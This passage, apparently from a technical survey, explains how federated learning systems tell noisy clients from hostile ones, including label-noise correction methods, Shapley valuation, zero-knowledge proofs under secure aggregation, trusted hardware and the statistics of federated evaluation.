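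An attacker could also exploit the threshold by sacrificing a few obviously bad clients to make the server more lenient with the rest. The server lowers the threshold when it finds many suspicious clients, so that it doesn't exclude too many honest ones during a wave of attacks. If 30% of a round's clients look suspicious, the threshold drops by 0.15.

Reputation works only if the server can recognise a returning client. With ten clients per round out of 100, each takes part about 20 times in 200 rounds, which is enough to build a record, but a phone that takes part only once has no record to use. FLARE also assumes that clients can't forge identities. If they can, an excluded client can register again under a new name and start with a reputation of 0.5, which is enough for full trust when the threshold is at its base value.

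## Telling poor data from hostile data

How an operator should respond to a suspicious client depends on why the client looks suspicious. The operator can repair a faulty base station and give its updates less weight in the meantime. A hostile station should be removed. The operator should keep an honest station that serves an unusual area, because no other station can supply its data. But as NIST noted, a malicious participant often looks just like an honest one with poor data.

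Most work on honest faults deals with wrong labels (label noise). Its methods assume a cooperative client that can check and correct its own data, and they offer little protection against a careful attacker. P V and colleagues describe clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker slightly alters the inputs but leaves the labels correct, though they consider it infeasible when clients' data are heterogeneous.

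### Clients that filter their own data

In *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning* (Tuor, Wang and colleagues, 2020), clients discard unsuitable examples before training starts. Whoever requests the model first trains a rough version of it, the benchmark model, on part of a small clean dataset. Each client runs the benchmark model on its own examples and sends the resulting losses to the server. A high loss suggests that an example is mislabeled or irrelevant to the task.

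To choose a cutoff, the server compares the clients' losses with the losses on clean examples that the benchmark model hasn't seen. Suppose the clean losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the clients' losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 3 and 4. All of the clean losses are at most 0.8, but only two thirds of the clients' losses are, so the gap at 0.8 is one third. If the server drops every client loss above 3, the gap shrinks to one fifth, and if it drops every one above 0.8, the two sets match. The server measures this gap at every loss value and picks the cutoff that makes the largest gap as small as possible. Each client then trains only on examples whose loss is at or below the cutoff.

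Tuor and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters from 370 simulated clients. In one test they added an equal number of images from other collections, and in another they mislabelled about 37.5% of the data. Both times, the model trained on filtered data performed nearly as well as one trained on only the clean data, even when the benchmark dataset was 1% the size of the original. Across their experiments, filtering improved accuracy by up to 25% compared with training on all the data.

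The benchmark examples in these tests came from only a few of the writers, so the filter seems to tolerate ordinary differences in handwriting. But a correct example from a rare group can also have a high loss, and Tuor and colleagues measured only overall accuracy. They also assume that clients are trusted and cooperative, whereas a hostile client could ignore the cutoff.

### Finding and relabelling noisy clients

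Discarding a mislabelled scan wastes a usable image. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedCorr* that dissimilar clients aren't necessarily malicious and that their data may be useful once the labels are corrected.

Their method looks at how a client's model spreads out its predictions. After training on clean labels, the predictions cluster tightly around one answer per class. Wrong labels pull them towards other classes in many different directions. For each prediction $x$, the client measures the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest other predictions and estimates the number of directions in which they spread:

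$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 1.7. Neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5, because in a space with many dimensions most neighbours lie near the outer edge. The client averages the scores over its examples and sends the server this one number. Training then proceeds as follows:

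1. All clients train in turn, several times over, and the server adds up each client's scores.
2. The server fits two bell curves to the totals and treats the clients in the higher group as noisy.
3. Each noisy client divides its own examples in the same way, by loss. It relabels those with the highest losses if the global model is confident of a different answer.
4. The server trains for a while with only the cleaner clients, and the others use the improved model to relabel more examples.
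5. All clients train together in the usual way.

Xu and colleagues tested FedCorr on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients that held similar data. When about 60% of the clients had at least half of their labels randomised, FedCorr reached 92.5% accuracy and plain averaging reached 81.2%. ARFL, a defence that gives dissimilar updates less weight, reached 64.3%, so treating noisy clients as attackers was worse than plain averaging. In the setting where the clients' data differed most, FedCorr reached 81.6% and plain averaging 67.8%.

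Relabelling accounted for little of this gain, since removing it lowered accuracy at the same noise level by only 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points, to below that of plain averaging, when Xu and colleagues removed the one-at-a-time training of clients in the first stage. Relabelling can also introduce mistakes, which they give as the reason FedCorr did slightly better with a few noisy clients than with none. Because the server adds up scores over time, a noisy client that joins late has a low total and can pass as clean.

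### Successors from 2025 and 2026

FedCorr needs enough clean clients to guide the others. *FedCova* (Zhong, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) avoids this requirement by having every client report the covariances of its model's features within each class, which describe how those features vary together. Wrong labels distort these covariances less easily than they distort class averages. The server combines the covariances into a classifier, which clients use to correct their labels.

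Before a client relabels anything, it subtracts its own contribution from the pooled statistics, so that it doesn't check its labels against figures that include its own errors. For example, suppose all clients together hold 100 examples of a class, with an average variance of 1.3 for some feature. If one client holds 20 of them, with a variance of 2.5, the average for the other 80 is (130 − 50)/80 = 1.0, and the client checks its labels against that value.

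The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous clients. In the last column, the wrong labels are concentrated on particular classes instead of spread evenly.

| | 40% of clients noisy, half their labels | 60% noisy, 70% of labels | 60% noisy, 70% of labels, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.4 | 52.9 | 43.4 |
| FedCorr | 84.9 | 67.2 | 30.7 |
| FedCova | 86.5 | 80.7 | 87.3 |

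Concentrated errors probably resemble swapped diagnosis codes more than random errors do. With concentrated errors, FedCorr did worse than no defence. Relabelling again added little to FedCova's result, less than three points in the middle column.

*FedRG* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of loss to find wrong labels, because a model that has seen few examples of a class gives them a high loss even when their labels are right. FedRG instead learns to group similar images without using their labels, then checks whether each image's group fits its label. Suppose 90% of the images labelled "cat" fall into group 1 and 10% into group 2. An image that belongs 95% to group 1 and 5% to group 2 scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 as a cat. An image that belongs 5% to group 1 and 95% to group 2 scores 0.14, so its "cat" label is suspect.

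In the hardest tests of FedRG, ten clients had very unequal data, and 40% of each client's labels were wrong. When the errors were random and followed the same pattern at every client, FedRG reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.6% for plain averaging and 35.8% for FedCorr. But just replacing the usual loss function with one that tolerates wrong labels gave 59.2%, so most of the improvement over plain averaging doesn't require finding the bad labels.

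*FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) reduces a noisy client's weight without excluding it. The method judges a client by how much its classes overlap with each other, so a client doesn't become suspect just by differing from other clients. If a client looks noisy, the server multiplies its weight by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance from its model to the nearest clean client's model. The server would therefore compare a noisy rural station with a clean rural one, if there is one. The method can't assess a client that holds only one class, and it is designed for labels that are wrong completely at random.

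### How well this works on real mistakes

Researchers usually create label noise by changing correct labels at random. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) attributes the underuse of methods for handling label noise in practice to their reliance on such synthetic noise and simplified settings.

The benefit is uncertain. On Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with about 39% wrong labels, FedCorr beat plain averaging by 2 points in Xu's tests (72.6% against 70.5%), by 16 points in Zhong's (56.7% against 41.1%) and by less than one point in *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025; 69.9% against 69.3%). The accuracy of plain averaging alone differed by nearly 30 points across these tests, so the set-up mattered more than the method. Part of the difference may come from reporting, since Xu and Jiang give the best accuracy reached during training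 and Zhong gives an average.

Jiang and colleagues compared eighteen methods, and none was best in every case. On a version of CIFAR-100 that contains human annotators' labeling mistakes, plain averaging did better than most methods designed to handle wrong labels.

A more modest use of these methods is to select labels for people to check. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) suggests that participants compare the method's estimated labels with their own and relabel some of the mismatches by hand. A hospital could give a doctor the 200 most doubtful scans instead of all 20,000. Checking by hand also protects unusual clients. If the likely next word differs in one region, automatic relabelling would replace a client's correct labels with the majority's, and the client would remain in training without the data that made it useful.

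### What a client's data is worth

An operator can also measure how much each client improves the model. The simplest measure is the model's accuracy with all clients minus its accuracy without that client. But if two hospitals hold similar data, removing either one changes the accuracy little, so both appear to contribute almost nothing.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, handles this better. Imagine that the clients join one at a time and record how much each raises the accuracy on joining. A client's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained by the group $S$, and there are $n$ clients in the full set $N$, then

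$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before client $i$.

Take three hospitals with invented accuracies. A and B are in the same city, and C is rural.

| Hospitals in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| A alone, or B alone | 80 |
| C alone | 60 |
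| A and B | 82 |
| A and C, or B and C | 90 |
| All three | 91 |

There are six orders:

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 2 | 9 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 30 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| **Average** | **15.7** | **15.7** | **9.7** |

The values add up to 41, the total gain from 50 to 91. Removing one hospital at a time would have given A and B a value of 1 each, although removing both would lower the score by 31 points. C looks like the worst hospital when judged by its own model, but adding it always raises the score by about 10 points.

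C's value depends on the test data. Suppose the operator tests only on city patients, C's model alone does no better than guessing, and adding C to any other group lowers accuracy by one point. C joins first in a third of the orders and adds nothing, and in the rest it lowers accuracy by a point, so its value is −0.67. An operator who removes clients with negative values would then remove an honest hospital. A hostile client can have a positive value if its backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

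Exact computation requires a model for every possible group of clients, and each model normally requires a separate training run. Three hospitals give eight groups, ten stations give 1,024, and 100 clients give about $10^{30}$.

Three approximations reduce the work. The operator can sample random orders and average the gains. In the example, A's gains range from 1 to 30, so 100 random orders still leave a typical error of about 1.4 points, and halving that error takes 400 orders. The operator can stop partway through an order once the accuracy is close to that of the full group, since the remaining gains will usually be small. The server can also keep the updates from one round and average different subsets of them, which requires testing many models but no new training. This method ignores how a client's absence would have changed later rounds, and it doesn't work under secure aggregation.

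### TriGuard-FL

*TriGuard-FL*, published in CVPR Findings 2026, values data before training on it. In each round the server sends out the mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$ of the features in the clients' data, along with the model. A client computes the features $\Phi(x)$ of each of its examples and keeps the example only if

$$(\Phi(x)-\mu_g)^\top\,\Sigma_g^{-1}\,(\Phi(x)-\mu_g) < \gamma$$

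This is the squared distance from the global mean, measured relative to the usual spread. The client then calculates a trust score from the difference between its feature distribution and the global one. It sends the server the score, its update, and its mean and covariance with noise added for privacy. The server keeps the updates from the clients it trusts least but tries to remove the harmful part of each.

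This rule could discard much of the data from unusual clients. The server computes $\Sigma_g$ by averaging the clients' own covariances, which leaves out the differences between their means. Suppose the features of seven city stations centre on 1 and those of three rural stations on −1, each with a variance of 0.25. The global mean is 0.4. A typical city example has a squared distance of 0.36/0.25 = 1.4, and a typical rural one 1.96/0.25 = 7.8. With a cutoff of 4, the rural stations would discard most of their data. If the server included the differences between station means, the variance would be 1.09 and the rural distance only 1.8.

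Like the confidence scores in the previous section, the audit relies on honest reporting. In the published algorithm, hostile clients poison their data but then run the audit as prescribed.

### When filters reject honest clients

Studies tend to report the finished model's accuracy rather than how many honest clients a filter excluded, so evidence on wrongful exclusion is mostly indirect. The best indirect evidence is how much a method's performance drops when clients' data become heterogeneous and there is no attack. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 clients CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators, about 40% of which were wrong. They either distributed the images at random or gave each client only some of the classes. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

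| | Similar clients | Some classes per client |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 88.4 | 64.1 |
| Krum | 75.6 | 15.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 85.8 | 47.6 |
| Median | 85.9 | 33.2 |
| Geometric median | 88.2 | 62.9 |
| FedELC, which corrects labels | 87.6 | 78.1 |

The annotators' mistakes are the same in both columns. Plain averaging loses 24 points, which shows that heterogeneous data are hard to learn from even without a robust aggregation rule. Krum loses 60 points and the median loses 53, presumably because both discard information that only a few clients have, as in Karimireddy's experiments.

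Even a fairly accurate filter can reject more honest clients than hostile ones. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are hostile, 10 are honest but unusual, and 85 are ordinary. If a filter rejects 90% of the hostile clients, 40% of the unusual ones and 5% of the ordinary ones, it rejects about 13 clients on average, and about a third of them are hostile.

Excluding those clients harms the people they represent, but as with label flipping, overall accuracy may barely change. If rural customers make up 3% of all customers and the model's accuracy for them falls from 90% to 70%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 points. A separate test for rural customers would reveal the drop, but it requires data from the group that the filter excluded.

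### What the server can infer from updates alone

If the server can see individual updates, it can tell that a client differs from the others, by how much, and whether the difference persists. It can't tell why, which is the same limit that robust aggregation runs into with heterogeneous data. Reputation scores add more observations of the same kind. To choose between repair, removal and acceptance, the operator needs information from outside the training process:

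| What the server sees | Honest explanation | Hostile explanation | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update ten times the usual length | A counter that reads too high | A scaled-up backdoor | A second measurement at the station |
| An update that opposes most others | Rural traffic | An attempt to reverse training | Trusted measurements from the same area |
| Two identical updates | Two copies of one dataset | One owner with two accounts | An identity check |
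| Repeated errors on one class | Swapped diagnosis codes | Label flipping | A second doctor's labels for a sample |

In the last row, the second doctor can show that the labels are wrong but not whether someone changed them on purpose. The hospital's response may be better evidence of intent. A hospital that made an honest mistake has good reason to correct its codes, and its later updates should then change. A hostile client could also correct its codes and wait for a better opportunity to attack, but until then it would be contributing good data.

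Such checks are feasible in a consortium of hospitals or banks, but rarely with a million phones. With phones, it is probably safer to limit the influence of every update, and keep the unusual ones unless there is other evidence against them, than to try to determine which clients are malicious.

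## Checking updates that the server is not allowed to see

Almost every check described so far, from Krum to reputation scores, requires the server to see individual updates, but secure aggregation reveals only their sum. An operator who wants both privacy and protection against bad updates therefore needs a way to test an update without seeing it.

### How a huge update hides behind a mask

In this example, three base stations mask their updates as before, in tenths and modulo 1,000. In each pair, one station adds the shared mask and the other subtracts it. The mask is 412 for A and B, 655 for A and C, and 190 for B and C.

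| Station | Update | Calculation | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 + 412 + 655 | 75 |
| B | 10 | 10 − 412 + 190 | 788 |
| C | 12 | 12 − 655 − 190 | 167 |

The messages add up to 1,030, which is 30 modulo 1,000. The total is therefore 3.0 and the mean is 1.0.

Suppose C is hostile and sends −30.0 instead of 1.2. Its message is −300 − 655 − 190 = −1,145, or 855 modulo 1,000. The server has no reason to find 855 more suspicious than 167. The total becomes 718, which stands for −282 if the upper half of the range represents negative numbers, and the mean falls to −9.4. The server may notice that the total is wrong, but it can't tell which station is responsible. If it discards the round, C can do the same in the next one.

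C can also spoil the total by masking a good update incorrectly. If it subtracts 755 instead of 655, the masks no longer cancel and the total is −7.0. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that the original secure aggregation protocol guarantees privacy against such clients but not a correct sum. The server therefore needs a way to check the masks as well as the hidden update.

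### What a zero-knowledge proof does

These checks usually start with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The client publishes a scrambled version of a number. Nobody can work out the number from it, and the client can't later claim that it contained a different one. In a common design, the commitment to a number $w$ is

$$c = wG + rH$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve and $r$ is a random number that the client keeps secret. Adding a commitment to 8 and a commitment to 10 gives a commitment to 18, so the server can add up numbers that it can't see.

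The client then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the server that the committed number meets some condition, without revealing anything else about it. Suppose a client wants to prove that its number, 11, lies between 0 and 15. It writes the number in binary as 1011 and commits to each of the four digits separately. For each digit $b$ it proves that $b(b-1) = 0$, which is true only of 0 and 1. It also proves that the digits, multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the committed number. Four binary digits can't represent anything above 15, so the server can verify the range without seeing any of the digits.

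To prove an equation about hidden numbers, the client has to answer a random challenge that it couldn't predict when it made its commitments. If the equation is false, the client has almost no chance of answering correctly. In practice, the client derives the challenge from a hash of its commitments, so the proof fits into a single message.

### Proving that an update is small

In Lycklama and colleagues' system, each client proves to a single server that its update is below a size limit, which can apply to each weight separately or to the length of the whole update vector. Clients also commit to their masks, and the server checks that the masks add up to the total mask it removes from the sum of the masked updates. The server discards an update if its size proof fails, but it has to abandon the round if the masks don't add up to that total.

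The modular arithmetic can let a large update pass a limit on length. Modulo 1,000, an update of 100 has a square of 10,000, which counts as 0, so the update would seem to have zero length. Clients therefore also have to prove that each weight is too small for this to happen.

The clients' updates stay private even if the server is malicious and colludes with some of the clients. The guarantee of a correct sum, however, assumes that the server follows the protocol. Lycklama and colleagues measured these costs for a model with 262,000 weights:

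| | Limit on each weight | Limit on total length |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the proof, strong machine | 154 s | 157 s |
| Creating the proof, weaker machine | 477 s | 514 s |
| Checking the proof, per client | 19–20 s | 19–20 s |
| Upload per client | 51 MB | 75 MB |

Without the cryptography, the upload would be about 1 MB. The server would take about 15 minutes to check 48 clients one after another, though it can divide the work among several processors.

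Spot checks make the per-weight limit much faster to enforce. The server waits until the client has committed to all its weights, then picks a random sample and asks for proofs about only those weights. If half a percent of the weights break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. Spot checks reduced the client's work from 154 seconds to 9 and the server's from 19 to 3. Training an image classifier with 273,000 weights then took 131 seconds per round, compared with 21 seconds for secure aggregation alone. An attack that needs only a few oversized weights could go undetected, but Lycklama and colleagues think it would have to be extremely sophisticated. Spot checks don't work for the limit on total length, because a single unchecked weight could make the sum of squares wrap around.

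The server also has to choose a limit without seeing any updates. It can ask the clients how long their updates are and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. Clients don't have to prove these reported lengths, since a minority of false reports can't move the median far.

A limit on update size stops the one-round model replacement that Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated. In Lycklama's experiments, a single hostile client that took part in one round failed to plant a backdoor under the limit, even when it adapted its attack. A client that took part in every round also failed with common images, such as green cars, but succeeded with rare ones. After 75 rounds, the model classified half of the targeted European-style sevens as ones, and after 500 rounds, another model classified half of the Southwest Airlines planes as trucks.

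Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistence unlikely with phones, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of them to have one selected round after round. But in a consortium of hospitals, every member may take part in every round, so a hostile member could attack in each one.

A client can also prove more than the size of its update. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a client proves that its hidden model is close to a reference model in both distance and direction. The server trains the reference model on its own clean data, much as in FLTrust. Clients have to download the reference model to create the proof, so a hostile client knows exactly what its model has to resemble.

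### When one cheat can stop the round

ACORN is another system in which clients prove to a single server that their updates are valid. According to *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for simulating secure aggregation, ACORN reduces the number of masks by having each client share masks with only some of the others. If every pair of 1,024 clients shared a mask, they would need 523,776 masks, but if each client shares masks with only 40 others, they need 20,480. The simulations left out ACORN's validity proofs, so they don't measure the proofs' overhead.

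*Armadillo* (2025) explains that in the basic version, ACORN-detect, the server can detect that a client cheated but may not obtain a result for that round. If 1% of clients are hostile and each round samples 100 of them, about 63% of rounds include at least one hostile client, and all of those could fail. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *EIFFeL* that a protocol should remove invalid updates and carry on with the rest.

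### Splitting an update among several checkers

Their system builds on Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017. In Prio, a client splits its data into random shares and gives one to each of several servers. An update of 8 might become 431 and 577, which add up to 1,008, or 8 modulo 1,000. Neither share alone reveals anything about the update. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the servers combine only these totals.

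The client also sends each server a piece of a proof that the hidden data pass a public test. The servers exchange a few messages and either accept or reject the data. If all of them are honest, the chance that they accept invalid data is at most

$$\frac{2M-2}{|F|}$$

where $M$ is the number of multiplications in the test and $|F|$ is the size of the number system. For a million multiplications and a system of $10^{19}$ numbers, that is about 2 in 10 trillion. The data stay private as long as at least one server is honest, but a single dishonest server removes the guarantee that the test catches invalid data.

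Servers that don't collude can check data without the more demanding cryptography that a single server needs. But industry contacts told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set this up, even when an outside non-profit ran one of the servers.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues avoid extra servers by having the clients check one another under a single server's supervision. They also use a kind of sharing that tolerates false reports. For instance, to share the number 8 among four clients, one can draw the line $8 + 5x$ and give the clients its heights at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 13, 18, 23 and 28. Any two of these points determine the line and hence the 8, while one point reveals nothing about the 8. If the third client falsely reports 30, the other three points still lie on one line and expose the error.

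If there may be up to $m$ hostile clients, the system uses a curve that takes $m+1$ points to determine. The hostile clients then can't reconstruct an honest update, even if they collude with the server. As long as fewer than about a third of the clients are hostile, the honest clients' points are enough to correct the false ones. But the server has to be honest for the system to keep bad updates out. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because whoever runs the server wants a good model.

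The clients can run any test, including variants of Zeno, that checks one update at a time and uses public settings. With 100 clients, ten of them hostile, a round of training a handwritten-digit classifier took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack.

The guarantee that no honest update is lost depends on every honest update passing the test. A rural station can find out that its update fails, because the test is public. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note only that such a client has no incentive to take part in the round.

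### Testing hidden updates on clients' data

Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, go further and test each hidden update on other clients' hidden data. Clients split their updates, along with a few of their training examples, into shares for a small group of computers. These computers then run a joint calculation on the shares, known as secure multi-party computation, in which none of them sees the inputs:

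1. They check that each update is no longer than a multiple of the median length.
2. For each client, they draw a random committee of other clients, large enough to have an honest majority.
3. They measure how much the client's model improves on the previous global model when tested on each committee member's examples. They drop the highest and lowest results and average the rest.
4. They keep the best-scoring updates and multiply the others by zero. Only the final sum becomes visible, so nobody learns which clients failed.

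Privacy depends on an honest majority among the computers. If two of three collude, they can reconstruct both the updates and the training examples that clients shared.

Choi and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients, ten of them hostile, against attacks designed for each defence. They also let hostile committee members give every hostile update the best possible score and every honest one the worst. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent after 500 rounds.

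| Check on hidden updates | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit based on the median | 88.3 | 70.9 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Distance from a reference update | 96.5 | 79.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| Direction compared with the last global update | 86.3 | 71.4 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Accuracy on other clients' data | 97.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

Against simpler attacks, such as label flipping, all four checks gave similar accuracy on most datasets. A system that only has to withstand those attacks appears to gain nothing from the more resource-intensive check.

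The method also handled new kinds of clients better than checks based on length and distance did. When clients with photographs of house numbers joined a group that had trained on handwritten digits, those checks rejected all the newcomers' updates as too long. The committees accepted enough for the model to learn both tasks. But Choi and colleagues had switched off the method's own length limit for this experiment, so they weren't testing the version that had withstood the attacks. The server also always drops a fixed share of the updates. If it expects a tenth of the clients to be hostile, it drops a tenth of the updates, and a lone rural station's could easily be among them.

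The main obstacles are time and network traffic. The researchers simulated three computers on one laptop, assumed that all three followed the protocol, and used only ten test examples per client. With 20 clients and LeNet-5, a network with about 60,000 weights, testing took 20 seconds over a fast local connection and 175 seconds over a slower one, and required 70 MB of traffic. With ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, testing took 7 minutes over the fast connection and 58 minutes over the slower one, and required 2.2 GB. Checking the lengths of the ResNet-18 updates required another 9.6 GB.

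These times probably cover testing one client's update, not all 20, because they grow in proportion to the size of a single committee, which has three members for ten clients and five for 20. If so, testing all 20 ResNet-18 updates one after another over the slower connection would take about 19 hours. Many of the tests can run at the same time, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't yet scale well to larger models or more clients.

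### Checking the server

Clients may also distrust the server, which could leave out a competitor's updates or publish a model that it didn't compute from the clients' updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server proves to clients and outside auditors that it combined the updates as announced. The server sees every update, so the scheme suits consortia that want to audit the server but don't need to hide their updates from it.

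Clients post commitments to their updates on a public board where nobody can delete anything, and send the updates themselves to the server. The server discards updates whose cosine similarity to the average update is below a threshold $T$, averages the rest, and publishes zero-knowledge proofs for every step.

The rule has to be simple because some ordinary operations are expensive to prove. Sorting is one of them, which makes the median a poor choice, and so are divisions and square roots. For an update $w_i$ and the average $\bar w$, the server therefore doesn't prove the similarity itself. If $T$ is positive, it can prove two equivalent statements that need only multiplication and comparison:

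$$\bar w \cdot w_i \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (\bar w \cdot w_i)^2 \ge T^2\,\|\bar w\|^2\,\|w_i\|^2$$

Across three datasets and six attacks, with 10% to 40% of clients hostile, the method lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with training without an attack. Median aggregation lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1. The researchers' earlier method, which is poorly suited to efficient proofs, lost 1.8, so making the process verifiable reduced accuracy by about one point.

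For a model with 100,000 weights and 100 clients, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that the server would need 108 seconds to create the proofs and an auditor would need 9 seconds to check them. For a million weights and 1,000 clients, the estimates are 30 and 14 minutes. These figures come from a calculator that estimates running time on a large cloud server. Their prototype took minutes at the scales they tested and needed hundreds of megabytes of storage. If clients also have to prove that they prepared their updates correctly, which matters when the server might collude with some of them, checking takes roughly three times as long.

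The proofs don't reveal which updates the server discarded, or how many. This deprives attackers of feedback, but a rural hospital could also take part for months without learning that the server had rejected all its updates. An auditor would confirm that the server had applied the published rule correctly, even though the rule might be a bad one for that hospital.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read. If the server combines updates in such an area, clients can encrypt their updates so that only the protected program can decrypt them. The program can then sort the decrypted updates, compare them in pairs or test them on reference data, with far less computation than proofs require. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention SEAR as a robust aggregation scheme that relies on this kind of hardware.

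Clients need some evidence that the right program is running, which they get through remote attestation:

1. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the program it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that ultimately depends on the manufacturer.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published program.
4. If they match, the client encrypts its update for that program and sends it.

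A matching fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. Clients also have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas, for example by measuring how long operations take, and anyone who obtains a signing key can falsely certify that a program ran.

Attestation could also let the server check its clients. If a phone's protected hardware ran the training program and signed the resulting update, an attacker could no longer replace the update with a crafted one. The attacker could still poison the training data, but Peng and colleagues found plain averaging fairly robust to that. Checking only that a client is a genuine phone is easier, but it doesn't show that the phone's owner hasn't altered the training program.

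### A correct calculation on false data

All these methods check a calculation or the size of its result. A more ambitious method could require the client to commit to its whole dataset and then prove that its update is exactly what the prescribed training produces from those data. The proof would have to cover every step of training, so it would take far more computation than a proof about size. It would rule out model poisoning, but not label flipping or faulty measurements. A base station whose counter reads ten times too high could commit to its wrong readings and correctly prove that it had trained on them.

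A client can carry out some attacks using only false data, and a proof that it trained correctly on that data would not expose them. When Lycklama and colleagues used images of random noise as the trigger for a backdoor, a client that only poisoned its data did about as well as one that crafted its updates.

A size limit can hide a fault at an honest client. Clients know the limit, and honest ones shorten their updates to stay within it. If the limit is 2, the station with the faulty counter sends an update of size 2 instead of 10, along with a valid proof. This reduces the harm to the model, but an operator who saw the original 10 could have sent a technician. Under secure aggregation, the operator has no sign that anything is wrong with that station.

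Commitments are more useful if someone can inspect the data later. Suppose a hospital commits to its scans and labels before training and proves that it used them. If the finished model confuses two diagnoses, an auditor with legal access can ask the hospital to open the commitment. The hospital can't substitute a corrected file, so the auditor sees the data it trained on. The auditor would still need a doctor to say which labels are wrong.

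## How much confidence the whole model deserves before release

The checks described so far mostly apply to updates, but the operator also has to test the resulting model. The most varied test data are on the clients.

In federated evaluation, clients test the model without training it:

1. The server sends the finished model to held-out clients, which took no part in training.
2. Each client runs the model on its own labelled examples.
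3. It reports how many examples it tested and how many the model got right.
4. The server combines the reports into an overall accuracy.

Clients that helped train the model would probably give it too high a score, because large networks can memorise training examples. Held-out clients avoid this problem, but their labels may be just as unreliable. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time will score only about 86%. Mistakes that also appear in the training data raise the score instead. If the training hospitals' software swapped two diagnosis codes and a held-out hospital uses the same software, that hospital's test will count the swapped answers as correct.

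### How precise is a score of 90%?

Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 test examples right. If the examples are independent of each other, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.019$$

The accuracy is therefore 90%, plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. If the operator repeated the test many times with new examples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

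Examples from the same client are rarely independent. Suppose the 1,000 examples come from 20 base stations with 50 each. The model is right 94% of the time at 17 city stations but only 67% of the time at three rural ones, which still averages 90%. An error at one station now makes further errors at that station more likely. The correlation between two results from the same station is about 0.1 in this case. With $m$ examples per client and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

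$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$$

The 1,000 examples contain only as much information as 169 independent ones, so the margin of error grows by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of 1,000/169, to 4.5 points.

More examples from the same stations would hardly help. Here is the margin of error for an accuracy of 90% and a correlation of 0.1:

| Clients | Examples per client | Margin of error |
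|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 5,000 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.1 points |

Cross-device systems can easily recruit 200 phones, but a consortium of ten hospitals can't recruit more just for a test, and any hospital it holds out for testing can't contribute to training. The true margins for small groups are also wider, because the operator has to estimate the correlation from a few clients' scores. For 20 clients, this raises the margin from 4.5 to about 4.8 points.

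None of these margins accounts for a biased choice of clients. If all 20 test stations are in cities, even a narrow interval describes only the model's accuracy in cities.

### When the testers lie

A hostile client can test the model and report whatever it likes. If two of the 20 stations falsely report zero and the other 18 report an average of 90%, the overall average is

$$\frac{18 \times 90 + 2 \times 0}{20} = 81$$

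A nine-point drop could easily be enough to block a good model. Falsely high scores have less effect on a good model, since two false scores of 100% would raise the average only to 91%. The same two scores would help a bad model more, raising the average to 64% if its true accuracy is 60%.

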